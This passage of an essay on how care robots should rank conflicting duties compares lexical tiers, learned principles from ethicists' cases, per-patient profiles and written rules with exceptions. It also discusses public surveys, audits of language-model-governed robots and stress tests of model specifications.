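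Welsh told Bartneck that people have spent years pointing out the bugs in Bentham's "data model", and this is surely one of them. With tiers, the pan counts as a basic physical need and the match as a want. The robot compares the actions at the third tier, where only the pan does any good, and stops there, so even a hundred viewers would not change its choice.

Strict priority gives a worse answer when the higher-ranked claim is weak. Suppose a patient is slightly chilly and asks for a second blanket (force 1), while the man in the next bed needs the robot to connect a video call so he can watch his daughter's wedding (force 50). The call meets a want, or perhaps a basic social need, and either one ranks below the blanket, so the robot fetches the blanket and the man misses the ceremony. Almost any nurse would connect the call first, and the chilly patient would agree if asked.

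The problem grows over a whole shift. On a ward of thirty patients somebody nearly always needs a drink or help turning over, so a robot that follows strict priority may never get to keeping anybody company. Programmers call this *starvation*, which happens when a computer always runs the most important job first and the unimportant ones never run. John Rawls, from whom Welsh takes lexical priority, warned that the lower principles in such an order never come into play unless the higher ones make limited demands that people can finish meeting. The bodily needs of a ward don't meet that condition, because they keep recurring.

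Ranking fairness first causes a different problem. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons imagine two residents who want the remote for different programmes. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that this is fair because he saw his favourite show the day before. If a third resident needed a bedpan meanwhile, a robot that always put fairness first would settle the dispute over the remote before bringing it.

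Welsh presumably had more serious unfairness in mind. He told Bartneck that fairness is one of the things that separate the surgeon who kills one patient for the organs from the person at the tram lever. Putting fairness in the top tier correctly rules out the killing, however many patients need organs. Designers could keep that result and still have the robot bring the bedpan if they ranked an unfairness no higher than the thing people are sharing. A quarrel over the television would then still rank as a want.

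### Two patients who both need a bedpan

If one patient can wait two minutes and the other half an hour, the duties don't clash, because the robot can go to the first and then the second. They do clash if the patients in beds 4 and 9 can each wait only five minutes and each delivery takes four, because the second bedpan will arrive three minutes late.

Both claims are basic physical needs, so lexical priority cannot rank them and the robot must compare their moral force. Suppose the designers score the harm of a soiled bed at 8 for the patient in bed 4 and at 7 for the patient in bed 9, who has dementia and will soon forget it. The robot will then go to bed 4 every night that both ask at the same time, because of a one-point difference that nobody measured accurately.

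Adding up forces within a tier can also recreate the football match problem. If one patient is choking (force 60) and twenty others are thirsty (force 4 each), the thirsty patients' claims add up to 80, so the robot serves water instead of helping the choking patient. The tiers don't prevent this because all of these claims are physical needs and so fall in the same tier.

Welsh also borrows the *floor constraint*, a guaranteed minimum, from Rawls's tradition in political philosophy. A society may aim for the highest average income, for example, but only if nobody falls below a set level. In experiments that the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran in the 1980s, groups asked to agree on a rule for sharing income mostly chose this one. The constraint is meant to prevent a group from increasing its total by abandoning somebody. On a ward, the floor might be that no patient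 is left unable to breathe, and that none soils the bed twice in a row because the robot went to somebody else. Under the first rule, the robot goes to the choking patient, and under the second, it goes to bed 9 the following night.

A floor can also limit the neglect of lower-tier duties. If every patient must have some company each day, a lonely patient who falls below that minimum gets a visit even when another patient wants a drink, which ranks higher. Because such a floor overrides the order of the tiers, the designers would have to decide which floors may do that. They would also have to keep the floors low enough for the robot to meet them all, or the floors would clash and need their own ranking.

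When two patients' claims are about equal, the robot should take turns or pick at random, and then keep to its choice, unlike the e-puck robot that turned back halfway. It should also call a nurse for the patient it leaves. The ranking determines only what the robot itself does, and the ward's staff may be able to help the other patient.

### A patient who refuses help he needs

A man with a heart condition refuses his evening pill. He is awake and knows what the pill is for. If the harm of missing it has a force of 90 and the violation of his autonomy in making him take it has a force of 40, the robot still doesn't make him take it, because autonomy is in a higher tier than harm.

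Laakasuo and Francis gave people stories in which a doctor orders a nurse, human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total and a field study with 30. People were more accepting of both human and robot nurses who respected the refusal, and they minded force more when a robot used it. The results did not depend on whether the patient lived or died afterwards.

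Now suppose the robot would only ask him again in half an hour. That bothers him a little, and he did say no, so asking gets an autonomy force of 1. The harm of missing the pill is still 90 but belongs to a lower tier, so strict priority forbids the robot to ask, which is hard to accept. Strict priority would also forbid part of the bedpan rule, where the robot asks a patient who has refused the pan whether she wants a nurse. The designers fixed that verdict before anybody had a ranking, so strict priority fails an existing test case.

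Designers could count a violation of autonomy only above some threshold, so that one reminder is allowed and ten are not. They would then have to choose the threshold, and the priority would no longer be strict. Or they could argue that a reminder serves the man's autonomy, since he may have forgotten a dose he wanted to take. That is sometimes true, but designers could say the same of almost any interference, and a man who has clearly said no could reasonably be annoyed by it.

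### Triple theory ++

The tiers belong to a larger moral theory that Welsh calls *triple theory ++*, apparently after C++. He builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 2011 that three rival traditions in ethics, when stated carefully, lead to the same principles.

- From the consequentialism of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, Welsh takes moral force.
- From Kant he takes the formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everybody to follow, and the ban on treating anyone as a mere means.
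- From T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, he takes proper motivation and the idea that a principle is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it.

Welsh adds lexical priority, the floor constraint and a *local veil of ignorance* partly because "reasonably reject" is too vague for a program to apply. Rawls's veil of ignorance has people choose principles without knowing what place in society they will have. A local veil presumably does this for a single situation, so the patients in beds 4 and 9 would agree on a rule before knowing which bed was theirs. Neither would accept "always serve bed 4", since each might be in bed 9, and this is a better argument for taking turns than any the arithmetic provides.

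Welsh uses theories of human need to spell out proper motivation, including that of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who arranged needs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. Maslow's influence probably explains why the tiers put physical needs above social ones. It is plausible that people usually attend to physical needs first, but it doesn't follow that a slight physical need should outrank a serious social one, and the blanket and wedding cases suggest that it shouldn't.

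The theory could be used to correct the tiers, because the man who missed the wedding could reasonably reject a principle that ranked a blanket above the wedding. But a program that calculates by tiers will not account for his objection unless a designer has turned it into a floor or a threshold.

### Learning the ranking from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, also start from Ross's prima facie duties, and they use machine learning to supply the ranking that Ross left out. Their program uses inductive logic to look for a principle that fits people's verdicts on particular cases, so the result is a rule that people can read.

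The Andersons' first system for medical ethics, MedEthEx, dealt only with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or challenge it. They scored both actions on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program used the differences between the two actions' scores. The scale allowed 18 cases of this kind. The Andersons gave the program four, and the principle it found was correct in the other 14, according to a consensus of ethicists.

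Under the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy and challenging it scores −1, a gap of three. If the patient is confused or frightened, accepting scores only +1 and the gap is two. The principle allows a gap of two to prevent harm, but not a gap of three. Both this principle and Welsh's tiers have the health worker respect a clear-headed refusal whatever the consequences, but only this principle can require a challenge when the refusal is not fully autonomous.

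Four cases is very few, and the 14 test cases came from the same small grid, so this was not a hard test. It does show that ranking three duties takes little information once somebody has done the scoring.

The Andersons then put a principle into a small humanoid robot, Nao, which reminds patients to take medicine. The robot balances the same three duties for a patient they assume is a competent adult. According to Scientific American, the overseer, usually a doctor, tells it when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the most good the medicine could do and how long before that good is lost. From these figures the robot keeps recalculating how far it is satisfying or violating each duty. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes better than waiting, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or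 lose considerable benefit.

This handles the case of the man and his heart pill. Suppose the harm from missing the pill builds up evenly and reaches its full score of 2 after twelve hours. After six hours it has reached 1, and by then the case for another reminder is strong. Skipping a vitamin tablet has a harm of 0 and taking it has only a small benefit, so neither figure ever gets high enough to override his refusal.

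This robot's principle is to challenge the patient whenever failing to do so would allow harm or seriously neglect his welfare. It makes no exception for a fully autonomous refusal, even though the patient is competent. Under MedEthEx, a health worker would accept the same man's decision about the same pill. A reminder is perhaps less intrusive than trying to persuade him, but an email to his doctor is not obviously less intrusive. So the two principles, each of which summarises the cases people put into it, do not provide a general ranking of autonomy against harm.

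The Andersons have also imagined a fuller version, EthEl, spending a day in a care home. The robot leaves its charger to offer residents drinks, breaks off to fetch a nurse for someone in distress, and returns to the charger once its battery is low and nobody needs it. Duties gain weight while EthEl neglects them, which is why it eventually recharges. A robot built this way would not neglect the lonely patient indefinitely, because the patient's claim would grow until it outweighed a small request for water.

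GenEth, the later program, does not assume that its designers know at the start which duties matter. An ethicist enters cases one by one, and the program infers which features the cases need. To check its decisions, five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the program's. They agreed with it least on medical treatment, where respecting autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. A care robot will face that conflict most often.

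### Cases on which ethicists disagree

The method depends on cases with an agreed answer. The Andersons think ethicists agree about most cases in any particular setting. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide on its own. They repeat the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply to van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who had criticized the reasons for building moral machines. There they recommend keeping humans in the loop when people have not agreed on the ethics.

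Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act is itself a moral choice, and draw a comparison with the difference between active and passive euthanasia. They add that people lose any good the machine would have done. The objection holds for a robot on a night shift. If it stops whenever ethicists would disagree, the patient is still affected, and the designers have chosen that outcome without saying so. The Andersons' policy needs to state a default, such as calling a nurse and staying with the patient until the nurse comes.

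Suppose an old man living in a care home has had three glasses of wine with dinner and asks the robot for a fourth. He may fall on the way to the bathroom if he drinks it, but he is an adult and the care home is now his home. His request is a good test of how the robot ranks its duty to protect him against its duty to respect his choices.

Welsh's tiers can be applied only after somebody has classified the request. If the wine is a want, his physical safety outranks it and the robot refuses. But then it should have refused the first glass too, since that also slightly raised his risk of falling, and under strict priority any added risk outranks a want. If the request is an exercise of autonomy, the robot brings the fourth glass and would also bring a seventh. No classification lets the robot pour three glasses and hesitate over the fourth, as most good carers would.

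The Andersons' scores can do this, because the harm rises with each glass and at some point crosses the level at which the robot should challenge him under the learned principle. But ethicists would probably disagree about where that point is, or about whether a care home should set one at all. Under the Andersons' own policy, the robot should then leave the decision to a human, and it is not clear why that should be the nurse rather than the man himself, who has already decided. A sensible verdict is that the robot should tell him this is his fourth glass, ask if he would like some water with it, and bring the wine unless his doctor has recorded a specific danger, such as a sleeping pill.

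Misselhorn would adapt the ranking to the individual user. She thinks the Andersons' three duties are too coarse, because they lump physical health together with mental well-being and leave out self-respect, bodily integrity and privacy. She also calls their learned rules rigid, since the same rule applies to every patient. Her alternative uses a fixed list of values for care, drawn from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of what people need to live well, but weights them differently for each user. In a training phase, the robot asks the user to choose between options in a range of scenarios and builds a profile of how they rank the values. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user comments on its decisions. The robot would intrude less on someone who prizes autonomy and doesn't worry much about accidents than on someone more anxious.

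Using a patient's profile to rank duties is attractive for the wine and the heart pill, where the robot owes both duties to the same person. It doesn't help with beds 4 and 9, because each profile ranks only that patient's own values and can't determine which patient should wait. Misselhorn had not built the system when she described it, so nobody can yet say how well such profiles predict what people want on a bad night.

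### Critical and non-critical medicine

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, also consider refused medicine, using a hypothetical care robot that gives people medicine at home. Obeying a user who refuses respects her autonomy but may fail to prevent harm. Townsend and colleagues make the robot's choice depend on whether the medicine is critical, and add urgency as another factor that can change it. They neither write a general ranking of duties nor have the robot learn one.

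People make this choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out. The group maps the decision on a *decision ladder*, a diagram from the study of human performance that breaks a decision into the steps of taking in information, weighing options and acting. Those involved then write the outcome as rules with *defeaters*, conditions that defeat the rule, much like the exception clauses for the curtains. A rule in this style, written here as an illustration, might be:

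*When medicine is due, the robot must offer it, unless the user refuses, in which case it must accept the refusal, unless the medicine is critical, in which case it must explain the risk and offer once more, unless she still refuses, in which case it must tell a nurse, at once if the dose is urgent.*

Unlike strict priority, the rule lets the robot ask again without letting it use force, and it does not mention specifics such as wine or bedpans.

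The method draws on a study of human performance that distinguishes rule-based behaviour, which follows stored rules, from knowledge-based behaviour, in which people compare options by predicting the results. Here the group around the table compares the options and the robot follows the rules. That seems the right division for a conflict everybody can foresee, but it gives the robot no way to resolve one that the group did not foresee.

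Townsend and colleagues also ask the group to choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if each of them might be the user. They cite experiments in which people behind the veil were more likely to favour the worst off than people who knew their own position. They do not claim that the resulting verdict is morally correct, only that accountable people chose it after deliberating. Designers can build a robot from such verdicts, but a nurse who thinks one of them is wrong will want more than a record of how it was reached.

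### When a new case contradicts the ranking

A nurse can learn Welsh's six tiers in a minute, and a robot that uses them can briefly explain its choices to her, for example that a bedpan is a physical need and a television programme is a want. The moral forces are much less transparent. If she asks why bed 4 scored 8 and bed 9 scored 7, the robot can tell her only that somebody estimated the scores.

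The Andersons' learned principle is also readable, and because the program learns it during design, people can inspect it before the robot reaches a ward. But the designers can justify its threshold only by pointing to the training cases, and Hooker and Kim would add that these record no more than ethicists' intuitions. Written rules with exceptions are the easiest to check one at a time but the hardest to understand as a whole. Misselhorn's profiles would be the least predictable for staff, because the ranking of duties would differ between patients and change with use.

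The approaches differ more when a verdict contradicts them. For example, the man should get a second reminder, but Welsh's tiers rule it out because it is in the wrong tier. Changing the numbers can't fix this, even if the harm of missing the pill goes from 90 to 9,000. The designers can swap autonomy and physical needs, but then the robot may force pills on people, which contradicts the earlier verdict. They can also move reminders out of the autonomy tier. That works, but designers may be tempted to do it for every failed case, relabeling wants as needs or needs as wants. Eventually the tiers would fit any verdict, and designers could no longer learn anything from testing them.

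With a learned ranking, the designers add the new case and run the program again. This usually moves a threshold, and nobody has to rewrite anything. But the new threshold also applies to cases that nobody has looked at, so a better answer about heart pills may change the answer about antibiotics without anyone noticing. The remedy, as in Beck's cycle, is to rerun every earlier test.

Sometimes no threshold can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. Suppose a woman has visitors when her pill is due. The scores for harm, good and autonomy are the same as in an earlier case where the ethicists told the robot to remind the patient, but now they say it should wait, because her visitors don't know that she is ill. No principle built on those three scores can give both answers. Either one of the verdicts is a mistake, the scale is too coarse to show a difference between the cases, or the list of duties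 is incomplete. Here the list lacks a duty to protect privacy. GenEth handles contradictions of this kind by having the ethicist look for the missing feature. This is the most useful way any of these systems handles a hard case, because the contradiction shows the designers where to look.

Designers who use written rules would add the exception "unless she has visitors, in which case it must wait until they leave or ask her in private". This is the safest fix because it changes nothing else in the specification. It is also the narrowest, so they will need another exception when the robot has to remind her about a hospital appointment.

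It seems best to give a care robot specific rules for clashes that people can foresee, such as when someone refuses medicine, and a general ranking of duties for the rest. The ranking should include minimum requirements, and a minor claim under a higher-ranked duty should not override a major claim under a lower-ranked one. When two actions score nearly the same, the robot should treat them as tied, since the scores are too rough to separate them. It should then call a nurse or, if none can come in time, alternate between the two actions.

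## Who decides the right answer

Designers who decide that a robot should connect a patient's video call before it fetches a blanket are relying on what they think a nurse would do, possibly without asking one. This does little harm in the bedpan case, where anyone they asked would agree. In the cases of refused medicine and a fourth glass of wine, the answer depends on whether they consult ethicists, the law, the people who give and receive care, or the general public.

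These sources differ in what they know and in what they are entitled to decide. A pharmacist may know better than the patient how much she needs her heart pill, but the patient has the right to refuse it.

### Ethicists

In Highstead and colleagues' scheme, philosophers write every test. The Andersons also took their verdicts from ethicists and had five of them check the program's decisions. Such a check shows that the program agrees with ethicists, which is useful only if ethicists are usually right.

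Ethicists are probably more useful for their reasons than for their verdicts. An ethicist can point out that designers who let a patient refuse a wash but not a pill need to explain the difference. She can also notice that a test case leaves out a relevant fact, such as whether the patient understands what the pill is for. Designers can use such remarks without trusting her judgement, because they can turn each one into another test case.

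A philosopher can't consent on a patient's behalf. A panel's agreement also carries less weight if the designers picked its members, and the approval of five philosophers will not satisfy a family that complains about a robot.

### The law

Lawmakers have the authority to impose a verdict. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, carers must assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless somebody establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she can't. So if a clear-headed patient refuses her heart pill, the robot clearly must not force it on her. Capacity under the Act also depends on whether a person can understand and weigh the relevant information, which supports the clause in the bedpan rule about a patient who doesn't seem to understand.

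The law leaves most of a ward's decisions open, though, such as whether the robot should go to bed 4 or bed 9, or how many reminders are too many. Conduct can also be lawful but poor, like bringing every bedpan a few minutes late. And lawmakers mostly had human carers in mind. The 2005 Act lets carers restrain a person who can't decide for herself if restraint is necessary to protect her and proportionate to the harm, but the drafters of that permission probably weren't thinking of robots.

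### Carers and patients

A patient who is able to decide has an authority over her own care that nobody else has. If she refuses the bedpan, that decides the matter for her on that occasion, but not for other patients.

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues report interviews with 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, with an average age of 80. An anthropologist read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many thought so much about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They were divided about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a person would know what she was doing. Many others said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons, or she could check the order with the doctor. Designers could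 turn these answers into a test in which a patient asks who ordered her medicine and why, and the robot has to tell her and offer to fetch a person who can reconsider.

The residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything. A person who has already lost most of her independence may put up with treatment she would once have rejected. If designers recorded her acceptance as the expected verdict, they would build her low expectations into the robot.

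Carers know other things, such as how long a task takes when somebody has to stand and watch the machine. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with experience in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs, or helped patients walk. They then rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7.

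All four robots scored well on ethics, with averages between 5.8 and 6.5. The robot that helped patients into bed scored 0.18 points below the delivery robot and 0.32 below the walking robot on ethics, and about 0.3 below the delivery and monitoring robots on usefulness. The differences are small, and physical contact doesn't explain them, because patients wear the walking robot, which scored highest on ethics. Participants may have liked that it lets patients do something for themselves. One wrote that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine moved them, while another said that helping people to walk again would give them a more dignified life. Others wanted staff to be able to step in, or asked who would be responsible if the robot injured someone during a transfer. In all three countries, many participants doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards.

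These carers would probably be a little happier for the robot to fetch a bedpan than to lift a patient onto one, because fetching it resembles delivering supplies and lifting her resembles helping her into bed. But the ratings measure how people feel about a kind of machine, so they don't give designers the expected verdict for a specific case, such as what the robot should do if the patient winces when it moves her.

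Carers also have their own interests. A lighter workload was among the most common reasons for welcoming the robots, and some participants worried about losing their jobs. Carers can say what will work on their ward, but designers shouldn't accept an answer that saves staff a walk and leaves the patient worse off.

### The general public

Taxpayers and future patients have some claim to a say in how a public hospital uses its robots. Surveys are the obvious way to consult them, but their answers can depend heavily on the details of how a case is described.

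Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results of a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. The poll asked about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she orders her care robot to bring her a drink. The poll also asked about Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke and wants junk food.

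The poll received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey one who didn't. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. Some may have said it shouldn't even though it had changed their own answers, but the published results don't show how many.

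Anyone can answer an online poll, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The shift between the two versions is more informative, because it suggests that a test case about a drink should state who owns the robot, which designers could easily leave out. Designers would then have to work out why ownership matters. It may stand for the right to give the robot orders, so a robot that the hospital sent home with Emma would be working for the hospital. But that explanation is incomplete, because even if Emma's daughter had bought the robot, she couldn't order it to leave her mother without a bedpan. Ownership seems to affect which of a patient's wants the robot serves, and much less whether it meets her needs.

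One respondent suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and doctor to go through the programming together. The second idea seems better, because Emma would make the decision herself, at a time when she wasn't asking for a drink.

The experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues show more clearly which details affect people's judgements, because the researchers varied them systematically. In every version of their story, a doctor has ordered the medicine, and the nurse, human or robot, either obeys the order or respects the patient's refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on ten statements, using a scale from 1 to 7.

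| Participants | Detail added to the story | How far the robot scored below the human when it used force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 in a library in Espoo, Finland | None | 0.97 |
| 981 online | The nurse is good at the job, or bad at it | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if bad |
| 268 in a library in Helsinki | The patient is alive the next day, or dies | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 online | The doctor is human, or is an AI | 1.44 |

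These samples total 1,884 people. The total in the paper's abstract is higher, at 2,150, partly because it includes the 219 people the researchers excluded from the first online experiment. When the nurse respected the refusal, participants generally rated the human and the robot about equally.

Designers can't simply copy the right answers for a care robot from human nursing. Study participants rated a human nurse who was bad at the job about a third of a point higher for obeying the doctor than for defying him, but they made no such exception for a robot.

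Respondents rated the nurse's decision lower when the patient died, whatever the decision was, although nothing in the story linked the two. Designers have to choose a verdict before anyone knows the outcome, so a survey they use to choose it should leave the outcome out. Respondents were also told that the medicine was not absolutely necessary, which makes this a fairly easy case for respecting the patient's refusal. They might have answered differently if the medicine had been keeping the patient alive.

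In a survey that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, the researchers took the part of a company developing a care robot. They recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 223 of 304 responses. Respondents considered Annie, who refuses her medicine and will become ill without it. The survey varied the illness across eight conditions, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each one, respondents marked which of twelve actions the robot could permissibly take, from doing nothing to restraining Annie and giving her the medicine by force. The researchers then turned the answers into rules.

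Agreement was above 75% for about half of the combinations of illness and action, and the researchers based their rules on cases like these. Under these rules, the robot should always repeat its request and never restrain a patient. If the illness is severe, it should also record the refusal and tell the doctor or somebody the patient trusts. This partly supports the design of the Andersons' robot, which emails the doctor about a serious missed dose but not about a missed vitamin tablet. Respondents disagreed about whether the robot should tell anybody about a minor illness, and about how far it could restrict Annie if the illness was severe.

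The method is an easy way to find verdicts that hardly anybody disputes, but someone else has to decide the disputed cases. The respondents' median age was 34 and few worked in healthcare, so most were judging what a robot might do to other people. They also can't authorise everything they agree on. A hospital is free to adopt their ban on restraint, which is stricter than English law is for human carers, but a vote for restraint would not have made it lawful or overridden the patient's refusal.

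### Training a robot on people's verdicts

Designers can also train a robot on people's verdicts instead of writing rules from them. The Open Roboethics initiative did this for a delivery robot that needs a lift someone else is using or waiting for. According to Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), eight people ranked four possible responses in twelve versions of the situation. A learning algorithm then tried out responses, receiving the largest reward for the one people had ranked highest, until it consistently chose that response. If the mail is urgent, the robot explains its errand and asks whether the person is in a hurry. If the mail isn't urgent, it lets the person go first.

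Eight people are far too few to settle lift etiquette, but the example is useful because an engineer could check everything the robot learned. With only twelve situations and four possible responses, she could write it all in a table.

A robot that runs on a language model has no such table. It can take in any situation described in words, and its behavior comes from training on a very large amount of text and further training on which answers are better.

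### Auditing robots that run on language models

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested four language models as if each were controlling a robot: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Newer models have since overtaken all four. They wrote nine scenarios in which the robot has to choose whom to help first. In the care scenarios, it chooses between helping three residents with dementia or only one, between a child and a grandparent who are both in distress, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need a rehabilitation session.

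The audit posed each scenario in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. It used four styles of prompt and ran every version 100 times. The model could answer only A or B, and the audit collected 57,600 decisions.

For comparison they used the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. In all four countries, people leaned toward sparing the larger group, the young, and those of higher status, but the strength of the preference varied. For example, the preference for the larger group was much stronger in the United States than in Japan. Ng and Kasneci tested whether a model's preferences were also stronger in the countries where people's were. They compared the countries in pairs and calculated

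τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong one. Overall τ was only 0.086, and the best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. About half of the time, a model gave the same answer in all 100 runs.

Telling a model which country it was in made no difference overall, and adding a request to reason step by step made τ slightly negative. Adding examples of local attitudes as well raised τ to 0.319. Ng and Kasneci wrote those examples to fit the data they were scoring against, so some of the gain may only show that models follow hints in the prompt. Ng and Kasneci disagree, because the gains were uneven and GPT-4o didn't improve at all.

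It isn't clear that a robot ought to match local opinion. Ng and Kasneci say that the survey data show general tendencies, not moral truth, and that rights or anti-discrimination law may require something else. A robot that followed opinion in any of the four countries would tend to favor the chief executive over the homeless patient. This would appall most nurses, and a test that counted it as the right answer would be a bad one.

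The audit's findings about consistency don't depend on which answer is right. In nine of the 16 versions of the rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient every time. In 14 of the 16 versions of a scenario where a robot had to rebook tickets for a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, GPT-4o chose the celebrity every time. In the English scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. A hospital could therefore get one policy or its opposite depending on which model its supplier used, without anyone at the hospital having chosen it.

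The forced choice also rules out sensible responses. A nurse might see one patient now and book the other into the next session, and the people in the lift study wanted the robot to talk to the person. The audit shows what the models do without these options, which is only part of what a ward needs to know.

### Stress-testing a written specification

Companies that train language models often write down how the models should behave, in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and training then rewards answers that fit the document. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that these documents often contain contradictions and gaps, so the people and algorithms that rank the answers have to use their own discretion. A nurse can find a gap in the bedpan rule by reading the rule, but training a model fills such gaps, and there may be no record of how.

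In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these gaps using a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs from the list and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

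Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since the companies train their models on different documents. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. In a random sample of scenarios, all five OpenAI models complied 76% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. In scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with one another, those figures were 18% and 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues take these shared failures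 as a sign that the specification itself is faulty, because five quite different answers should include an acceptable one.

They found several kinds of fault when they read the scenarios:

- **Contradiction.** The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. Some requests could come from a researcher or from somebody dangerous, so any answer breaks one of these principles.
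- **Vagueness.** Models are supposed to take an objective point of view, but it's unclear what that means for a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions.
- **Missing detail.** All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defence. Some went on to suggest safer ways to stay safe and others just refused, but every answer passed.

Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because of what it left out. When a rule allows both readings, the result depends partly on who the judge is.

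Feng and colleagues' checker, which looks for conflicts between a care robot's written rules, can prove that a particular fault is absent. Comparing several models' answers can't prove that, but it works on rules in ordinary prose and can turn up situations that nobody had thought of. Designers of a care robot could give several models the ward's rules and a few thousand variations on the refused pill, then look at the cases where the models disagree. People would still have to decide those cases and check some of the ones where the models agree, because models can all make the same mistake.

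### What a pass is worth

The logical form of the bedpan rule covers 32 combinations of facts. Suppose an engineer tests one in which a pan could injure the patient and the patient hasn't refused it. If the robot calls a nurse instead of bringing the pan, the engineer knows it will do the same for every other patient with those facts, because the program ignores everything else, including the patient's name and language.

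Any part of a description may affect a language model's answer, so a pass is good evidence about that description and weaker evidence about similar ones. In Ng and Kasneci's Chinese care scenarios, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 versions. In the Chinese service scenarios, they leaned toward the older person in 13 of 16. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a tester who had run only the care scenarios would not have expected it.

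A model's answers can also vary from one run to the next. If the robot fails with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A robot that ignores three requests in every hundred still has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score over 100 runs. On a ward where 30 patients each ask for something four times a day, it would ignore three or four requests daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and that covers only one wording of one case.

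A fix is also harder to check in a trained model than in a written rule. Designers who change a rule can read the new wording and see whether it covers more than the case that failed. A model retrained on the failed case will pass that case whether it learned the general point or only the one answer. To tell the difference, designers have to keep some cases out of the training, as the Andersons did with 14 of their 18.

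Learned systems are still useful. A language model may well act sensibly in a situation that nobody foresaw and the written rules don't cover. Even a robot that follows written rules will probably need a learned system to recognise when something a patient says is a refusal.

Designers can use the language model only to classify whether the patient has refused, and a written rule to determine what the robot does in response. People can then agree much more easily on the correct answers for the model's tests, such as whether "not just now, love" is a refusal. Nurses can label thousands of such remarks, and engineers can count how many the model gets wrong.

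## What test cases cannot settle

When a care robot offers a patient a bedpan and she says "not just now, love", two nurses may label her reply differently. One may think she refused, while the other thinks she asked the robot to come back later. They disagree about how to describe the case, and asking her what she meant can often settle the disagreement.

Two nurses might agree that a patient refused help getting to the toilet and will probably wet the bed within the hour, but disagree about what the robot should do. One wants it to go back and ask again, and the other wants it to wait until she calls. Because they already accept the same facts, another fact about her won't necessarily help them agree, although comparing her with a similar patient might.

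Two nurses might agree that the robot should go back to the patient after ten minutes and quietly ask again. One says that asking again respects the patient's autonomy because it gives her another chance to decide. The other says it intrudes on her autonomy a little, but that her comfort justifies the intrusion. They disagree about what autonomy means, though they both use it to judge the case. A test case cannot record this disagreement, because it contains only a situation and a verdict, and the nurses agree about both.

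### Agreeing about the bedpan, disagreeing about dignity

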